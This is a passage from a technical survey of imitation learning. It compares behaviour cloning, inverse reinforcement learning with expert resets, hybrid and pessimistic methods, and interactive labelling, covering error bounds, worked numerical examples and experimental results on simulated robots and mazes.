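interactions, leaving out constants and logarithms, and there are T steps. Here ε is the error in choosing each step's policy, measured as lost future reward divided by T. With two actions and ε = 0.1, all thirty steps together come to 324 million interactions, which isn't far below the billion leaves of the tree. The advantage appears on longer tasks. Doubling the horizon to 60 multiplies the formula's total by 16, to about 5 billion, while the tree grows to about a billion billion leaves.

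MMDP would require a thousand policies for a thousand-step task, while NRMM (no-regret moment matching) trains only one. In each round, NRMM picks a random step, resets the learner to an expert state from that step, takes a random action and then follows the current policy to the end. The total reward from that point estimates the action's Q-value. A no-regret algorithm then updates the policy using the estimates from all rounds so far. Each round needs at most about as many interactions as one step of MMDP. The number of rounds depends on how fast the average regret falls, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ or faster after N rounds.

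The price of the faster search is a weaker guarantee. Let ε be the average of these errors over the T steps of MMDP, or over the rounds of NRMM. Both algorithms then guarantee only that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon T^2$$

This is the same quadratic growth as for behaviour cloning, and it occurs in the cliff example. The learner described earlier steps over the edge 10% of the time at the first of 100 steps. Under NRMM, only one practice rollout in a hundred begins at that step, so the average error is 0.001, but in use every rollout begins there and the learner loses 10 points on average. Ordinary IRL also starts every practice rollout at the first step, so it would measure an error of 0.1 and have a stronger signal to correct it.

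### Planning around a later mistake

Behaviour cloning has the same worst-case bound and needs no practice, so resets are worth using only if they have some other advantage. Swamy and colleagues illustrate one with an environment of three rows. At each step the learner can move up or down a row or stay. The expert always stays in the middle row, and the aim is to avoid the bottom row.

Let T be 100. Suppose the learner's policies for steps 3 to 100 always stay in the same row, the policy for step 2 moves down 10% of the time, and we have to choose a policy for step 1. Behaviour cloning copies the expert and stays in the middle row. One time in ten, the learner then slips into the bottom row at step 2 and stays there for the remaining 98 steps. Swamy and colleagues write the resulting loss as εT(T − 1), which is 9.9 for ε = 0.001. MMDP runs the later policies before choosing, so its rollouts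 include the slip. It therefore moves up at step 1, and a slip at step 2 only brings the learner back to the middle row. The loss is zero, even though the learner disagrees with the expert at step 1.

This works only if the candidate rewards treat the top and middle rows alike. If one of them rewarded only being in the middle row, moving up would look worse than risking the slip. MMDP has no such advantage on the cliff, where no first step makes up for a later fall.

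### FILTER

Ordinary IRL has an error bound that grows only linearly with T, but it may need an exponential search. NRMM avoids that search, but its error bound grows faster than linearly. FILTER (fast inverted loop training via expert resets) combines the two by beginning each practice rollout with an expert reset with probability α, and with an ordinary start otherwise. It is the same as NRMM when α is 1 and close to ordinary IRL when α is 0. A designer can begin with α at 1 and lower it during training, so that the learner quickly finds a decent policy and then refines it from the true start.

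If ε is the error measured from expert states and $\varepsilon_0$ the error measured from ordinary starts, the imitation gap is at most

$$\min\left(\varepsilon T^2,\ \varepsilon_0 T\right)$$

Swamy and colleagues couldn't prove much more than this, because good performance on a mixture of two kinds of starting state doesn't easily translate into a guarantee for either kind, at least for flexible policies such as neural networks. The evidence for FILTER is therefore mostly experimental.

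They tested FILTER on three simulated robots and two large mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. With 25 demonstrations, behaviour cloning already matches the expert on the robot tasks, so they made those tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. On four of the five tasks, FILTER found strong policies much faster than the same algorithm with ordinary starts, and did better than behaviour cloning. On the robot tasks, α = 0.5 worked best, perhaps because the robots had to learn to speed up from a standstill before they could match the expert's gait. In the mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way, α = 1 worked best.

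The maze results are weaker evidence for resets than they first appear, because the original success came from resets combined with expert data. When Ren and colleagues ran FILTER on large mazes, it earned no reward. They explain that the strongest maze results of Swamy and colleagues had also used the expert's recorded actions to update the policy. According to the appendix of the 2023 paper, each update on the mazes drew on either the demonstrations or the learner's rollouts with equal probability.

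### Expert data without physical resets

Most simulators can start from any state, but nobody can reset a real robot to the middle of a backflip. Ren and colleagues looked for methods that don't need this, and began by asking how good the inner loop has to be. Suppose the reward player picks $f_1, \dots, f_N$ over N rounds and the learner answers with $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$. If $\bar\pi$ picks one of these policies at random for each episode, then

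$$J(\pi^*) - J(\bar\pi) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J_{f_i}(\pi^*) - J_{f_i}(\pi_i)\right] + T\,\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(N)}{N}$$

where Reg(N) is the reward player's regret. Because that regret becomes negligible over many rounds, the chosen rewards expose the difference between expert and learner about as well as the true reward would have. A learner that keeps up with the expert under the chosen rewards must therefore also keep up under the true one. It never has to find the best policy for any of them. Any search method with this property will do, whether or not it uses resets.

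Their method HyPE trains the policy on a mixture of the learner's own rollouts and the expert's demonstrations. The demonstrations include high-reward states, so the learner doesn't have to find them by chance. SQIL also trains on such a mixture, but it keeps the reward fixed, while HyPE keeps updating it. With M steps of policy search in each round, the first term of the bound is at most proportional to $T^2/\sqrt{M}$, so M has to grow like $T^2$ to keep the gap linear in T. This guarantee requires a realizable expert and strong assumptions about the environment and the class of Q-functions.

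HyPER goes further and learns a model of the environment, also from a mixture of expert and learner data. The learner practises inside this model, where resetting to an expert state costs nothing, and uses the real environment only to evaluate its policies and collect data. The model can be a local one. Its error matters on the states that the expert and the learner actually visit, and it can be badly wrong elsewhere. If $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the average error of the policy search and $\varepsilon_M$ that of the model, the first term of the bound becomes

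$$\left(\varepsilon_\pi + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_M}\right)T^2$$

The effect of a small modelling error can therefore still grow quadratically with the horizon. The square root makes this worse, because even an $\varepsilon_M$ of 0.0001 contributes 0.02 inside the bracket.

On four simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations each and occasional random actions, HyPE and HyPER reached the expert's level with fewer interactions than FILTER, ordinary IRL and IQ-Learn. Their lead was larger on harder tasks. HyPER used 150,000 interactions, compared with a million for the other interactive methods. Ren and colleagues suggest that both methods beat FILTER because they use the expert's actions as well as its states.

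The effect of each component is clearer in the mazes. HyPE made some progress but stayed below behaviour cloning. Adding resets in the real maze took it above behaviour cloning. HyPER also outperformed behaviour cloning, without any real resets, and needed roughly a tenth as much interaction as HyPE with resets to reach behaviour cloning's level.

HyPER's savings depend on having enough data to fit a good model. With only five demonstrations on the robot tasks, HyPER did rather poorly, while HyPE still learned faster than the other model-free IRL methods. In one of the mazes, samples of 10,000 or 25,000 steps barely covered some areas, so Ren and colleagues trained the model in advance on 80,000. Some of this data could come from other tasks in the same environment, which makes a learned model attractive for, say, a home robot that does many jobs in one kitchen. Ren and colleagues recommend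 FILTER when a simulator allows resets, and HyPE when the designer has neither resets nor a good model.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

A learner may still explore after expert data is added. In the tree, the demonstrations show that going left is good but nothing about going right, and an ordinary algorithm may overestimate the value of a branch it hasn't tried. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) propose treating such branches as bad. They run the inner loop with offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset. Many of these algorithms keep Q-values low for actions that the data don't cover. In the tree, every move to the right then gets a very low value, so the learner goes left without searching the other leaves.

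Offline algorithms normally have no way to detect their own mistakes. Wu and colleagues' method can detect them because it runs each new policy in the environment and adds the rollouts to the dataset. These rollouts provide the learner with data on what happens when it drifts from the expert's path, and the reward player with data on the learner's real behaviour.

They compared four pessimistic algorithms with SAC, a standard one, which also trained on a mixture of expert and learner data. The table gives the average number of training iterations each took to reach 90% of the expert's performance and hold it for five iterations in a row:

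| Policy search | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (not pessimistic) | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

CQL was between 1.5 and 5.6 times as fast as SAC, and some of the other speedups were far larger. But IQL and LB-SAC were slower than SAC on HalfCheetah, and AWAC's small lead on Hopper is within the noise. The averages come from only three or four runs. The learning rates for the pessimistic algorithms also vary by task, while SAC's stay the same, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

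The result was clearer in a small maze, where CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, behaviour cloning 74% and SAC 21%. To check whether CQL's pessimism made its policies fragile, Wu and colleagues replaced 1% of the actions on HalfCheetah with random ones. The best scores were then 107% of the expert's for CQL, 100% for SAC and 78% for behaviour cloning, so CQL had evidently learned to recover from the random actions.

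Unlike the work on resets, this approach has no proof that the number of interactions stays polynomial. Ren and colleagues prefer to avoid explicit pessimism, which they consider brittle in practice and intractable in theory.

### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

All these methods keep the learner close to the expert's path, which is poor guidance if the learner can't follow that path. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be the wrong approach when the expert isn't realizable, and Ren and colleagues leave the same question open for hybrid training.

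*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that expert resets can go wrong. First, the learner may be reset to a state that it would never reach on its own. A humanoid robot that practises dunking from a position near the rim gains little if it can't jump that high, and it would do better to learn a layup. Second, the learner may reach the state but be unable to continue as the expert did. A robot arm without a sense of touch can bring a peg close to a hole and still fail to insert it.

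Without further assumptions, no algorithm can search efficiently in every such case. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a result by Jia and colleagues (2024) for problems with two actions per step, a known reward and a policy class that doesn't contain the expert's policy. In the worst case, getting close to the best policy takes on the order of $2^T$ queries, either to the expert about the value of an action or to a simulator that can start from any state. This difficulty isn't caused by a shortage of demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs few demonstrations even when the problem is misspecified, but it requires known dynamics and compares every pair of policies in the class, which is infeasible for neural networks.

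They therefore look for a condition under which local search is enough. Write $A^\pi_f(s,a)$ for the Q-function of π minus its value function under the reward f. Their condition, reward-agnostic policy completeness, concerns the quantity

$$\Delta = \max_{\pi,\,f}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\max_a A^\pi_f(s,a)\right] - \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A^\pi_f(s,a)\right]\right\}$$

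where π and π′ range over the learner's policy class. The first term inside the braces is the improvement available in the expert's states if the learner could pick any action. The second is the improvement that some policy in its class can deliver. Δ is small if the class always contains a policy that captures nearly all of the available improvement, even if that policy acts differently from the expert.

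Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates reward updates with a backward search like MMDP's. Given unlimited expert data, N reward updates and |F| candidate rewards, its imitation gap is at most about

$$T\Delta + T^2\varepsilon + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{N}}$$

where ε is the error of the policy search. More practice reduces the second term, and if ε falls to 1/T, that term grows only linearly with T. More reward updates reduce the third. Neither affects the first, which is the cost of misspecification. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues require only that Δ stay below some constant as T grows. But with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed T anyway, so the bound is informative only when Δ is below 1. They also concede that the condition ignores whether anyone could recover from a mistake, which is what makes the cliff so hard.

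The best reset states are those that the best policy in the learner's class would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but other data, such as imperfect demonstrations by a robot with the same body, may cover its states. GUITAR can reset to states from this data as well as from the expert's. The benefit depends on the ratio of how often the best policy in the class visits a state to how often that state appears in the extra data, taken at the state where the ratio is largest. If this largest ratio is close to 1 and expert data is scarce, the extra data improves the guarantee.

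A direct test of the idea used a maze in which the expert had reached the goal through the upper corridor, but a barrier forced the learner to use the lower one. The two routes shared little more than the start and the goal. GUITAR solved the maze, while FILTER, which reset the learner to the expert's states, failed, as did ordinary IRL and behaviour cloning. In a milder version, a limit of 50 steps kept the learner out of the second half of the maze, and GUITAR learned faster than FILTER. Another test changed the limb sizes and joint ranges of two simulated robots. The learner's body couldn't take up the expert's positions, so it couldn't be reset to them, but resetting it to states from a robot with the same body as the learner sped up learning compared with ordinary IRL.

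In each of these tests, GUITAR's reset states came from a policy that already did about as well as the learner could. The results are good evidence about which states are useful, but a designer who had such a policy would have little need to train another. Full coverage seems unnecessary in practice. On the large mazes, resetting only to states from demonstrations shorter than 500 steps worked as well as using all the demonstrations, while resetting only to states from the longer ones failed.

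Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also tried a more realistic setting with no physical resets, less than one full episode of expert data, and extra data from an expert whose actions were sometimes random. To imitate a reset, they ran a cloned policy for a random number of steps before the learner took over. The better the cloned policy was, the more this helped. On the Humanoid task, where the cloned policy was poor, the imitated resets made no visible difference.

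## When learning from fixed demonstrations is enough

Practising in a simulator or questioning an expert is only worth the trouble if a learner with only recordings would do much worse. In 2024 Foster and colleagues found that behaviour cloning, which learns only from recordings, does much better than earlier theory seemed to show when a single policy covers all time steps, as it does in nearly every practical system. By 2021 Rajaraman and colleagues had proved that in small finite problems the imitation gap can grow with T² for every algorithm that doesn't know how the environment responds to actions.

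### Rates for small finite problems

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains where the T² comes from. In the hard problem, the learner has about a |S|/n chance at each step of reaching a state where it never saw the expert act at that step. If it guesses wrong there, it loses all later reward, so the losses add up to about |S|T²/n, as in the classical argument.

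Questioning the expert doesn't change this rate, because n practice episodes can miss states just as n demonstrations can. Questions do help when mistakes can be undone with little loss of reward, the case that Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) studied in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*. The gap then grows with μT instead of T².

Knowing the transition rule also helps, because the learner can plan its way back after a mistake. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD. It copies the expert wherever the demonstrations show what to do, and elsewhere chooses actions that bring its state frequencies close to the expert's. Its gap is at most about

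$$\min\left(\frac{|S|\,T^{3/2}}{n},\ T\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{n}}\right)$$

The 2021 work on the quadratic barrier proved that no algorithm can improve on $T^{3/2}$ once there are three or more states.

Many inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods match the expert's recorded frequencies everywhere, which gives only the second of these two rates. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) show why in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*. Suppose the expert's action always leads to one of two states with equal probability, but the demonstrations happen to contain 45 visits to the first and 55 to the second. A learner that tries to reproduce those numbers may take a wrong action to visit the second state more often. The demonstrations contain the right action for both states, so a cloned policy repeats it.

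Their remedy replays the expert's recorded actions many times in a simulator and stops whenever a run reaches a state where the expert's action is unknown. The extra runs smooth out chance frequencies before the learner tries to match them. With 100 states and T = 100, the worst-case rates are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Matching recorded frequencies | MIMIC-MD or replay estimation |
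|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 (everything) | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 (everything) | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

### A bound without the horizon

Foster and colleagues study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. Let Π be the learner's policy class and |Π| the number of policies in it. If the class contains the expert's policy and the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

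$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon T doesn't appear. It can still enter through R, the range of the total reward, or through the size of the class.

The first step of the proof is about whole rollouts. The probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so minimising the logarithmic loss over all steps picks the policy that makes the complete recordings most likely. Each demonstration is then one independent sample from the expert's distribution over rollouts, however long it is. Write $P_\pi(\xi)$ for the probability of rollout ξ under π. A standard result on maximum likelihood gives

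$$D^2 = \sum_{\xi}\left(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi}(\xi)}-\sqrt{P_{\pi^*}(\xi)}\right)^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no rollout in common.

The second step uses this distance to bound the lost reward. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward. Otherwise the learner loses at most R, so its expected loss is at most Rρ. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most 4D², and combining the inequalities gives the theorem.

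The classical difficulty was that the data come from the expert's states while the learner makes its mistakes in its own. This difficulty disappears because ρ is the same in both. We can let the expert act and check whether the learner would have agreed, or let the learner act and check the expert. Either way, a rollout without any disagreement has probability

$$P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

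The theorem avoids the extra factor of T without assuming that the learner recovers from mistakes. It counts the whole episode as lost after the first disagreement.

### What an average of mistakes leaves out

The older argument also had two steps, first bounding the average error per step, ε, by about ln(|Π|/δ)/n and then bounding the gap by RTε. Each bound is tight for some problem, but no single problem makes both tight.

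On the cliff with T = 100, the earlier learner steps over the edge at the start of one episode in ten (say, whenever the path is icy) and loses 10 points on average. A second policy disagrees with the expert at every step, but only in one episode in a thousand. Both have ε = 0.001, so the older bound on each policy's loss is 10 points, but the second can lose at most 0.1 because its ρ is 0.001.

The two policies differ in how likely they are to fit the demonstrations. The first contradicts about one demonstration in ten, so its chance of fitting 100 demonstrations perfectly is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, compared with 90% for the second. The policies that fit all the demonstrations despite a relatively large ε are therefore mostly those whose mistakes cluster in a few episodes, and for them the factor of T is unnecessary.

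Counting 0/1 mistakes can work as well as the logarithmic loss under ideal conditions. Foster and colleagues prove that if the class contains only deterministic policies, including the expert's, any policy that makes no mistakes on the demonstrations also has a gap proportional to R ln|Π|/n. But if training leaves a few mistakes, their average doesn't determine how many demonstrations contain one, and a training shortfall of ε can make the gap as large as RTε. An equal shortfall in the logarithmic loss adds only about Rε, though part of this difference arises because Foster and colleagues measure that shortfall per demonstration and the 0/1 shortfall per step.

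For a numerical comparison, take a class of a million policies and δ = 0.05, and ask how many demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 5% of R:

| Horizon T | Older bound | Logarithmic-loss bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33,600 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 336,000 | 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 3,360,000 | 2,800 |

For horizons of eight steps or fewer, the older bound is slightly better because its constant is smaller.

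### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends first on the size of the total reward, R. If the only reward is 1 point for finishing the task, R is 1 and the guarantee is the same for short and long tasks. If each step can earn up to 1 point, R can be as large as T, and the gap in points grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than T².

The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier lower bound, because the two concern different policy classes. There are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies that stay the same at every time step, so ln|Π| is |S| ln|A|. The 2020 lower bound allows a separate policy for every step, which makes ln|Π| T times as large. With R = T, the new bound then scales as T² again. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) therefore describes the horizon-free result as holding under weight sharing, where the same parameters determine the action at every step. Most neural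 networks used for imitation meet this condition, including the transformers behind language models.

Without sharing, questioning the expert helps. Foster and colleagues analyse a version of DAgger with the logarithmic loss and show that its gap is at most about

$$\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln|\Pi_t|$$

where $\Pi_t$ is the set of policies available at step t. If each step has its own policy, the sum equals ln|Π|, so DAgger replaces R with μ. On a 100-step task with R = 100 and μ = 1, the guarantee is about a hundred times better. If all steps share one policy, every $\Pi_t$ can be as large as Π, and the bound becomes μT ln|Π|/n. With R = T, this is no improvement unless μ is well below 1.

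Foster and colleagues also prove that for shared policies no method can do better than a rate of T/n in general, even if it can question the expert, knows the dynamics and never loses more than one point for a mistake. Their example has a common starting state and a rare one, and each episode stays in the state where it began. If the rare state comes up once in n episodes on average, there is about a 37% chance that n episodes never include it, which leaves the learner to guess between two actions. A wrong guess loses a point at every step of any episode that starts in the rare state. Being able to ask questions doesn't help, because the learner can't steer towards that state.

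This is a worst-case result, so interaction can still help in particular problems. Foster and colleagues add a state to the example that the expert never visits, but where the expert's answer would reveal its policy. A learner that goes there on purpose can identify the expert almost immediately. DAgger doesn't do this, because it never explores to gather information.

The expert must also be deterministic. Suppose the first action decides whether the learner earns 1 point per step for 100 steps or nothing, and the expert chooses well 60% of the time. After 10,000 demonstrations, a learner's estimate of that 60% is typically off by about half a percentage point, which changes its expected total reward by about 0.5 points. A deterministic expert would have shown the right action in the first demonstration. For an expert who acts at random, the gap is at most about

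$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}}+\frac{R\,\ln n\,\ln|\Pi|}{n},\qquad \sigma^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^{\pi^*}_t(s_t)-Q^{\pi^*}_t(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

The quantity σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its own reward. Randomly dodging a tree to the left or right adds nothing to σ² if both work equally well. In the worst case, σ² is R². With R = T, the learner then needs a number of demonstrations proportional to T² to get within a fixed number of points of the expert's reward, even if it can question the expert. But if no single action changes the future reward by more than μ, σ² is at most μ²T, and the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with T.

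Rajaraman and colleagues had found a faster rate for random experts in small finite problems, but it applies to the average over many possible datasets. In the example above, the learner is as likely to overestimate the expert's 60% as to underestimate it, so the gains and losses cancel in the average, but not for someone with only one dataset. Learning is harder still when the recordings sometimes contain corrupted actions. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), the guarantee for a natural version of cloning then worsens exponentially with T, even if the underlying expert is deterministic.

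Finally, the expert's policy must lie in the learner's policy class. If even the best policy in the class makes mistakes, and we know only its average error rate per step, the factor of T returns. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) argue that the main benefit of querying the expert arises in this case, because their learner has to represent only the expert's value function, not the expert's policy.

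### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by changing the task's length while keeping everything else as similar as possible. In each test, a neural network acted as the expert, and a freshly initialised network with the same architecture learned from the expert's rollouts. They rescaled rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every length.

The horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and in the Atari shooting game BeamRider. For a given number of demonstrations, the imitation gap hardly changed as the horizon grew in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer demonstrations help because they contain more examples of what to do.

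In the language task, a small transformer received the beginning of a bracket string such as "([" and had to add exactly T symbols that closed every bracket in the right order, with a reward of 1 for a valid string. Here the gap did grow with T. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because longer strings require a more complex expert and therefore a larger policy class. They multiplied the sizes of the network's weight matrices as a rough measure of complexity, and the product rose with T. This explanation fits the theorem, but it also means that the gap can grow with T despite a bound with "no dependence on T" when longer tasks are harder to represent. A simple driving game showed the same pattern more weakly.

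These results are good evidence that long episodes don't by themselves ruin a cloned policy, but weaker evidence that the logarithmic loss is responsible. Squared error did about as well in Walker2d and the driving game, and earlier work had already found that cloning suffers little from compounding errors on simulated robots. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites work showing that the logarithmic loss can fail for deterministic experts in such problems.

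Another measurement supports the emphasis on whole rollouts. In a single Walker2d training run with squared error, some policies had nearly the same validation loss but earned very different rewards. The estimated Hellinger distance between their rollouts and the expert's still predicted reward well.

Foster and colleagues apply the same reasoning to next-token prediction, which is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. If a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the answer's length has no separate effect on the bound. They therefore expect growing errors in long texts to come from the data, the architecture or imperfect training rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

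### Paying by the label

All these bounds count complete demonstrations. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Yichen Li and Chicheng Zhang argue that this leaves out the main saving from interaction, because a thousand-step demonstration contains a thousand expert decisions. They count each recorded state and action in a demonstration as 1 and each state the expert labels on request as C, where C is at least 1.

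STAGGER is a variant of DAgger that collects only one label per rollout, for a randomly chosen state, and updates the policy before the next rollout.

For a deterministic expert whose policy lies in the class, STAGGER's gap after N labels is at most about μT ln|Π|/N. The same budget covers CN/T complete demonstrations, and the theorem of Foster and colleagues then gives a bound of RT ln|Π|/(CN). STAGGER so has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. If a task offers 1,000 points and a mistake loses at most 10, labels can be up to about 100 times as expensive as recorded steps before STAGGER loses this advantage. If a single mistake can lose everything, μ equals R and STAGGER has no advantage.

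The example with the rare starting state shows how STAGGER saves labels. Each episode stays in one state, so a demonstration with a thousand steps repeats the same information a thousand times. STAGGER can use those thousand labels on a thousand separate episodes, which makes it far more likely to reach the rare state. Asking for all the labels in one rollout would lose this advantage, because the policy couldn't improve between questions.

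Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated robots with T = 1,000. When labels cost the same for STAGGER and behaviour cloning, STAGGER often needed far fewer to reach a given performance, and on several tasks it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many. The advantage was smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper.

WARM-STAGGER starts from some demonstrations and then queries the expert. The motivating example is a walker on a cliff edge who sometimes moves onto a safe slope. Below the slope is a rest area that the expert never enters. A cloned policy can get stuck there because no demonstration shows the way out. STAGGER's early policies keep falling off the cliff, so it learns slowly. WARM-STAGGER learns to walk along the edge from demonstrations, and it then needs only one query to learn how to leave the rest area. In a simulation of this problem, 800 recorded steps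 were enough for it to clearly outperform both cloning and STAGGER for the same total expert effort.

On the robots, the total budget was 400 labels for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. With C = 2, WARM-STAGGER did best on all four tasks when a suitable share of the budget went to demonstrations. However, 400 labels are less than half of one demonstration and 1,200 are only slightly more than one, so behaviour cloning had to learn from one or two stretches of consecutive, similar states. The experiments show that scattered labels are valuable when expert data are extremely scarce, but they are less informative for a designer who already has hundreds of recordings.

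Counting demonstrations makes sense when experts perform the task anyway, as drivers do, or when most of the work is in setting up each episode. Counting labels is better when someone has to study each state separately, for example to decide what a robot in a still image should have done. Short corrections fall in between. Li and Zhang note that a person who takes over for a few seconds may supply many labels with less effort than answering a separate question about each one. Neither count includes the learner's own practice. STAGGER starts a new rollout for every label, so on a physical robot 1,200 labels would require 1,200 runs of a partly trained policy.

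## When fixed demonstrations fall short

The horizon-free guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes that the learner can match the expert's actions exactly, that the policy class contains the expert's policy, and that the recorded actions are the ones worth copying. The first assumption fails for a robot arm with continuous joint angles, the second probably fails for a small language model that copies a much larger one, and the third fails when the expert makes random slips.

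### Errors in continuous actions

A policy that chooses a steering angle will almost always differ slightly from the expert, whereas one that chooses between left and right can match the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that n noiseless examples can be enough to learn a smooth function to within about 1/n, even though the chance of getting any new value exactly right is zero. In their proof, Foster and colleagues count an episode as lost at the first disagreement with the expert, so with continuous actions they would count every episode as lost.

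Small errors need not matter if they fade. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore study stable environments, where the effect of a push shrinks exponentially with time, both when nobody acts and when the expert acts. The environment is deterministic, and the learner doesn't know its transition rule. They consider offline methods that return a smooth policy, either without randomness or with the same random noise in every state. For every such method there is a stable problem on which the expected loss in use is at least about

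$$\min\left(1.05^{T}\times\text{error on the demonstrations},\ \text{a constant}\right)$$

The factor is 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If the environment is unstable without the expert's control and the state has enough dimensions, the factor becomes $2^T$ for every offline method, whatever kind of policy it returns.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In one numerical case from their construction, the state is a pair of numbers (x, y) and the action is a pair (u, v):

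| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | −0.875x + 0.75y + u |
| Next y | −0.75x + v | v |
| Expert's u | −1.5x − 0.75y | 0.875x − 0.75y |
| Expert's v | 0.75x | 0 |

Each expert brings its system to (0, 0) in one step. Without any control, both systems also go to (0, 0), but more slowly. The demonstrations all start with x = 0, so in both systems they show u = −0.75y and v = 0, followed by the state (0, 0).

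A learner that copies this still needs some response to states where x isn't zero. Near zero, any smooth policy is close to u = ax − 0.75y for some number a. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2. Errors shrink in system 1 only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes an error 1.1875 times as large at every step in either system, so an error of 0.001 passes 1 after about 40 steps.

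Doing nothing is safe in system 1 because y pulls x back towards zero, but copying the expert's response to y cancels that pull. In the full construction, half the episodes start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a curve too complicated to learn exactly. The learner's small error there leaves x slightly away from zero, which starts the growth.

An IRL method that works only from the same recordings has the same problem, because the bound depends on the resulting policy, not on how the method found it. Even the true reward wouldn't help, because all the hard problems share one reward function, so it doesn't reveal which system the learner is in. If the learner had the transition rule, it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. IRL usually involves practising in the environment, where a single step from a state with x ≠ 0 would distinguish the two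 systems.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated version of the stable problem. As training went on, the policies made larger errors when they were run, even though their loss on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first, but their errors didn't accumulate, and they eventually did better than every learned policy.

### Chunks, coin tosses and noisy demonstrations

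With action chunking, a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before it observes the state again. Roboticists do this for several reasons, such as coping with missing information about the state. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks also prevent the learner's error from growing exponentially when the environment is stable by itself. During a chunk the learner can't react wrongly to its own error, so the error has time to fade.

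Suppose the compromise learner in system 2 predicts four actions at a time, and the last three are zero, as in the demonstrations. The first action multiplies the error by 1.1875 and each of the next three steps multiplies it by 0.875, so the whole chunk multiplies it by about 0.80. System 1 may need longer chunks because errors there can grow for a few steps before they shrink.

Stability without control is a less restrictive requirement than it sounds, because many robot policies only output a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues point out that such a controller stabilizes the system the policy acts on.

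Randomness can also help if it depends on the state. In the example, a policy could toss a coin at each step to choose between a = −1.5 and a = 0.875. In either system, one choice removes the error in x and the other makes it 2.375 times as large. An error of 0.001 reaches 1 only after eight wrong tosses in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 256. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, can represent this kind of random choice. People usually recommend diffusion policies when the expert has several ways of doing a task, but here they may help even though the expert has only one.

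In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy outperformed ordinary cloning, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. They regard this evidence as preliminary. They also prove that for a broad class of smooth random policies, a version of the loss that gives more weight to rare large failures still falls more slowly with extra data than the error on the demonstrations does.

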